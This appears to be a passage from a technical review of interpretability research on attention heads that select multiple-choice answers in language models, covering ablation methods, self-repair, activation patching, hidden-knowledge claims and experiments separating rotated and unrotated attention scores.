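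Tulchinskii and colleagues report only multiple-choice accuracy, so their ablations leave the same doubt about specificity. Accuracy that is already near chance can't fall much further, which is why Huang recommends log-probability. A model that could no longer match options to their letters would score at chance even if it could still tell which option was right.

### How zeroing can mislead

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zeroing a head's output removes both its average and the part that varies with the input. Suppose a head always adds about 10 in some direction, and adds 1 more if the option it reads is correct. Zeroing removes all 11. Later layers were trained with that constant 10 present, so removing it could cause most of the drop in performance, even though it is the same for every question. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which removes only the variation.

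The difference between zeroing heads and mean-ablating them seems small in at least one relevant case. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics. Performance dropped by about 41% with zeroing and 36% with mean ablation. This is somewhat reassuring, but these are not the select-and-copy heads, and zeroing many more heads at once takes the model further from anything that occurred in training.

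Zeroing can also make a head look less important than it is, because other parts of the model compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect compensation for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B.

McDougall and colleagues traced part of this repair in GPT-2 Small by removing three heads that copy the right name to the output in sentences about two people. Copy-suppressing heads, which normally lower that name's probability, then had less to suppress, and this accounted for 39% of the recovery. Some backup heads also began to promote the name. The weak ablation results in the fine-tuned models could therefore mean either that the selected heads matter little or that those models have better backups.

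Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another normal run instead of setting it to zero. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ran the same multiple-choice question with the right answer in two different places. In Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the final token's vector at layer 24 of 32 made the model switch to the letter from the other run. They traced this effect to a single attention head.

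In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) patched Llama-3 on questions where a misleading passage had changed its answer. Replacing a head's output with its output from the run without the passage helped most for head 24 in layer 17. Tulchinskii and colleagues list a head with the same indices among the top 1% in Llama-3.1-8B on all four benchmarks. If both groups used the same model and numbered its heads the same way, the patching result is better evidence than the zeroing experiments that a select-and-copy head affects the answer.

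### When the head is right and the model is wrong

Tulchinskii and colleagues also compared the best head in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the model's output on each question. The table gives percentages of all questions, and the prompts contained no solved examples.

| | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the head right | 7.99 | 8.64 | 5.91 | 15.07 |
| Only the model right | 6.07 | 2.64 | 5.26 | 6.44 |
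| Both right | 61.09 | 79.26 | 76.69 | 48.06 |
| Both wrong | 24.85 | 9.46 | 12.14 | 30.43 |

The head was significantly more accurate than the model on every benchmark except HellaSwag. The test statistics are consistent with a sample of about 10,000 questions, so the table may include the 500 used to choose the head. Those 500 questions are too few to explain the gaps on CosmosQA or HaluDialogue.

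Tulchinskii and colleagues treat the questions that only the head got right as a direct test of whether the model loses the answer before its final decision. On MMLU, the head is right on 24.3% of the questions the model gets wrong, but a head that guessed evenly among the four real options would be right on 25%. The head isn't guessing, since it misses only 9% of the questions the model gets right, whereas a guessing head would miss 75%. Still, the 24.3% isn't much evidence that the model had the answer and lost it.

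A more informative figure would be the head's accuracy on mistakes where it picks a different real option from the model. A random choice among the remaining options would be right at most a third of the time. The published table doesn't separate these cases, but on CosmosQA the head was right on 47.7% of all the model's mistakes, already well above a third. On HellaSwag and HaluDialogue it was right on about 33% of them.

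Tulchinskii and colleagues describe the questions that only the model got right as cases where later layers corrected the head's error. The table can't show this, because it doesn't establish that later layers used the head's choice at all. Any two imperfect predictors will sometimes disagree, and when they do, each will sometimes be right.

### Agreement between heads across the layers

In the same model, Tulchinskii and colleagues counted how many of the 28 heads in each layer chose each option. When the model answered correctly, the right option became the most common choice about 68% of the way through the layers. It reached 22 heads at 82% and kept at least half of them to the end. When the model was wrong, no option got more than about half of the heads after 65%.

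They interpret errors as a "failure to consolidate", in which the later heads never converge on one option. This fits the counts better than the claim in their introduction that later layers tend to override the middle layers' result. If later layers regularly replaced a right answer with a wrong one, many heads should end up selecting the same wrong one. But their account isn't quite settled, because they also write in the same passage that later layers overwrite a correct selection when the model is wrong.

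Disagreement among heads may also accompany wrong answers without causing them, since hard questions would produce both. Agreement could also follow the model's decision. Once earlier layers have written a chosen letter into the residual stream at the final colon, later queries can contain that letter and match its option. Comparing right and wrong answers that the model gave with equal confidence would help to distinguish these explanations. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest using the number of agreeing heads to decide when a model should decline to answer, which could work whatever the cause.

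### Does the model know but not say?

*Inside-Out* (2025) makes probably the strongest case that models encode knowledge their outputs don't express. It defines hidden knowledge as an internal function that ranks answers more accurately than any function of the model's outputs. In three language models, internal scoring beat every output-based method, with an average relative gap of 40%. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes a similar gap between a linear probe and the model's chosen option.

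By that definition, beating the model's top answer isn't enough. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a neat counterexample. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the model's output scores for the two answers be

$$S = (0,\; Z-2)$$

The second score is −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. A probe that recovers $Z$ from the internal state is right whenever the model is wrong. But the second score also determines $Z$ exactly, so the model's output scores keep all the information about $Z$, which is lost only when we take the top answer.

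They then tested this on Pythia-1.4B, which had to recall which of six items belonged to a given name. At the last checkpoint, they trained one decoder on the final internal state and another on the output scores. On 193 mistakes, the internal-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the output-score decoder 18.1%. A more sensitive comparison also showed no advantage for the internal state, but the training set was small, so the test could have missed a modest one.

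PriDe's success on HellaSwag with Llama-3.1-8B suggests the same explanation. Training a decoder on the output probabilities for the head's 500 calibration questions would show which mistakes only the head can correct.

Another ordinary explanation is the answer format. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with four lettered options. Every model could produce the word "yellow", but some couldn't reliably give its letter. Olmo 7B learned to do so between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, when its accuracy rose from near chance to almost perfect. Before that, it in a sense had the answer without giving it, because it couldn't yet match the answer to its letter. For Llama-3.1-8B, where solved examples remove most of the head's advantage, letter bias and format seem to explain more than knowledge lost in the later layers does. The CosmosQA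 result in the DeepSeek model is harder to dismiss, but it needs the same comparison.

### Experiments that would separate the two scores

Removing a head removes its unrotated scores, attention logits and values together. If accuracy collapses, the result is equally consistent with the model using the unrotated scores and with it using the attention logits.

Changing queries and keys separately from values is more informative. Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues did this in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images. They asked the model for the letter inside a named shape, and built pairs of images and questions so that each kind of copied information would lead to a different letter. They ranked heads on 200 pairs, used another 100 to decide how many heads to keep, and reported results on 500 more.

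Copying queries from the other run into eight heads made the model look for that run's shape in 81.0% of cases. Giving eight heads the other run's keys made it use the other image's layout in 83.1%. Copying both made it select the same location as the other run in 95.0%. Giving the heads that make this match the other run's values left the answer unchanged in 95.4%. This is strong evidence that query-key matching selects the location. But the model still computed ordinary attention logits from the copied vectors, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the steering experiments, so neither study provides evidence for the unrotated score over the logit.

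Strictly speaking, the model doesn't use the unrotated score. Softmax receives the logits, so an edit that changes an unrotated score but no logit can't change the head's output. It is still an open question whether the rotation makes any practical difference to which option these heads select. If it doesn't, the unrotated score describes the selection well, even though the model never computes it.

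The proposed accuracy test alters the rotation angles to change distance while keeping content fixed. It becomes an intervention if the researcher puts the altered logits back into the head and runs the rest of the model. If the answers stay the same, even with no rotation, the selection doesn't depend on distance. The researcher should keep the total weight on the options fixed, because otherwise some of it could move to or from an attention sink. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each key, so the researcher should edit one head's logits rather than the stored key.

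In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed angles in this way in a robot-control model that plans 50 actions at a time. In one set of first-layer measurements, the first and last action tokens together received 7.6% of the attention given to actions. Without rotation they received 4.0%, an equal share. Giving two middle tokens the end positions moved the extra attention to them.

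Leaving out the rotation in layer 12 barely changed the share, from 15.7% to 15.4%. It fell to 4.0% only when Zheng and colleagues also removed rotation from the earlier layers. So a null result from one head would show that the head doesn't need its own rotation, but position could still reach it through the residual stream, as it did in the protein model. They also found that blocking attention to the end tokens changed the robot's success rate by less than four points, so a separating experiment has to measure answers as well as weights.

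*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) changed the rotation of only the first token's key and found little effect on the attention sink. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) warns that rotating stored keys doesn't reproduce the effect of reordering the prompt, because reordering also changes the vectors that earlier layers compute.

**Changing key content along one direction.** Adding a vector $u$ to a key changes the unrotated score by $q^\top u$ and the logit by $q^\top R\,u$ (before scaling). A researcher can choose $u$ so that only one of them changes.

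| Added to key A | Unrotated score | Attention logit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| About (1, −0.07) | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| (0, 1) | 2.0 | 1.14 |

The first edit can't affect the head's attention weights, and the second raises A's weight without changing its unrotated score. In a real head, a useful version of this test would use directions that naturally differ between right and wrong options and check which score better predicts the change in the answer.

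Sun and colleagues come closest to this. They found a single direction in the vectors at the option tokens that controls where the persuasion-sensitive heads attend, and changing it steered the model's answer. This supports the view that these heads select by the content of the keys. But the paper's formula for attention leaves out the rotation, and the edit generally changes both scores.

The direction also needs careful interpretation. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found heads in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whose queries and keys partly encoded an item's number in a list, so an edit might change "second option" rather than "correct option". *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that a direction optimised for its effect can shift attention more than copying the entire internal state from another run. Restricting the search to differences that occur between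 real runs limits this.

The size of the edit is informative too. Let $\beta$ be the angle between $q$ and $R^\top q$, the query with the relative rotation applied to it instead of to the key. The smallest edit that raises the unrotated score by 1 without changing the logit has length

$$|u| = \frac{1}{|q|\,\sin\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 radians, the edit has to be about ten times as long as it would be if $\beta$ were a right angle. Heads that rely on slow coordinate pairs have a small $\beta$ over short distances, so only large and probably unnatural edits can make their two scores differ. For those heads, it makes little practical difference which score an explanation uses.
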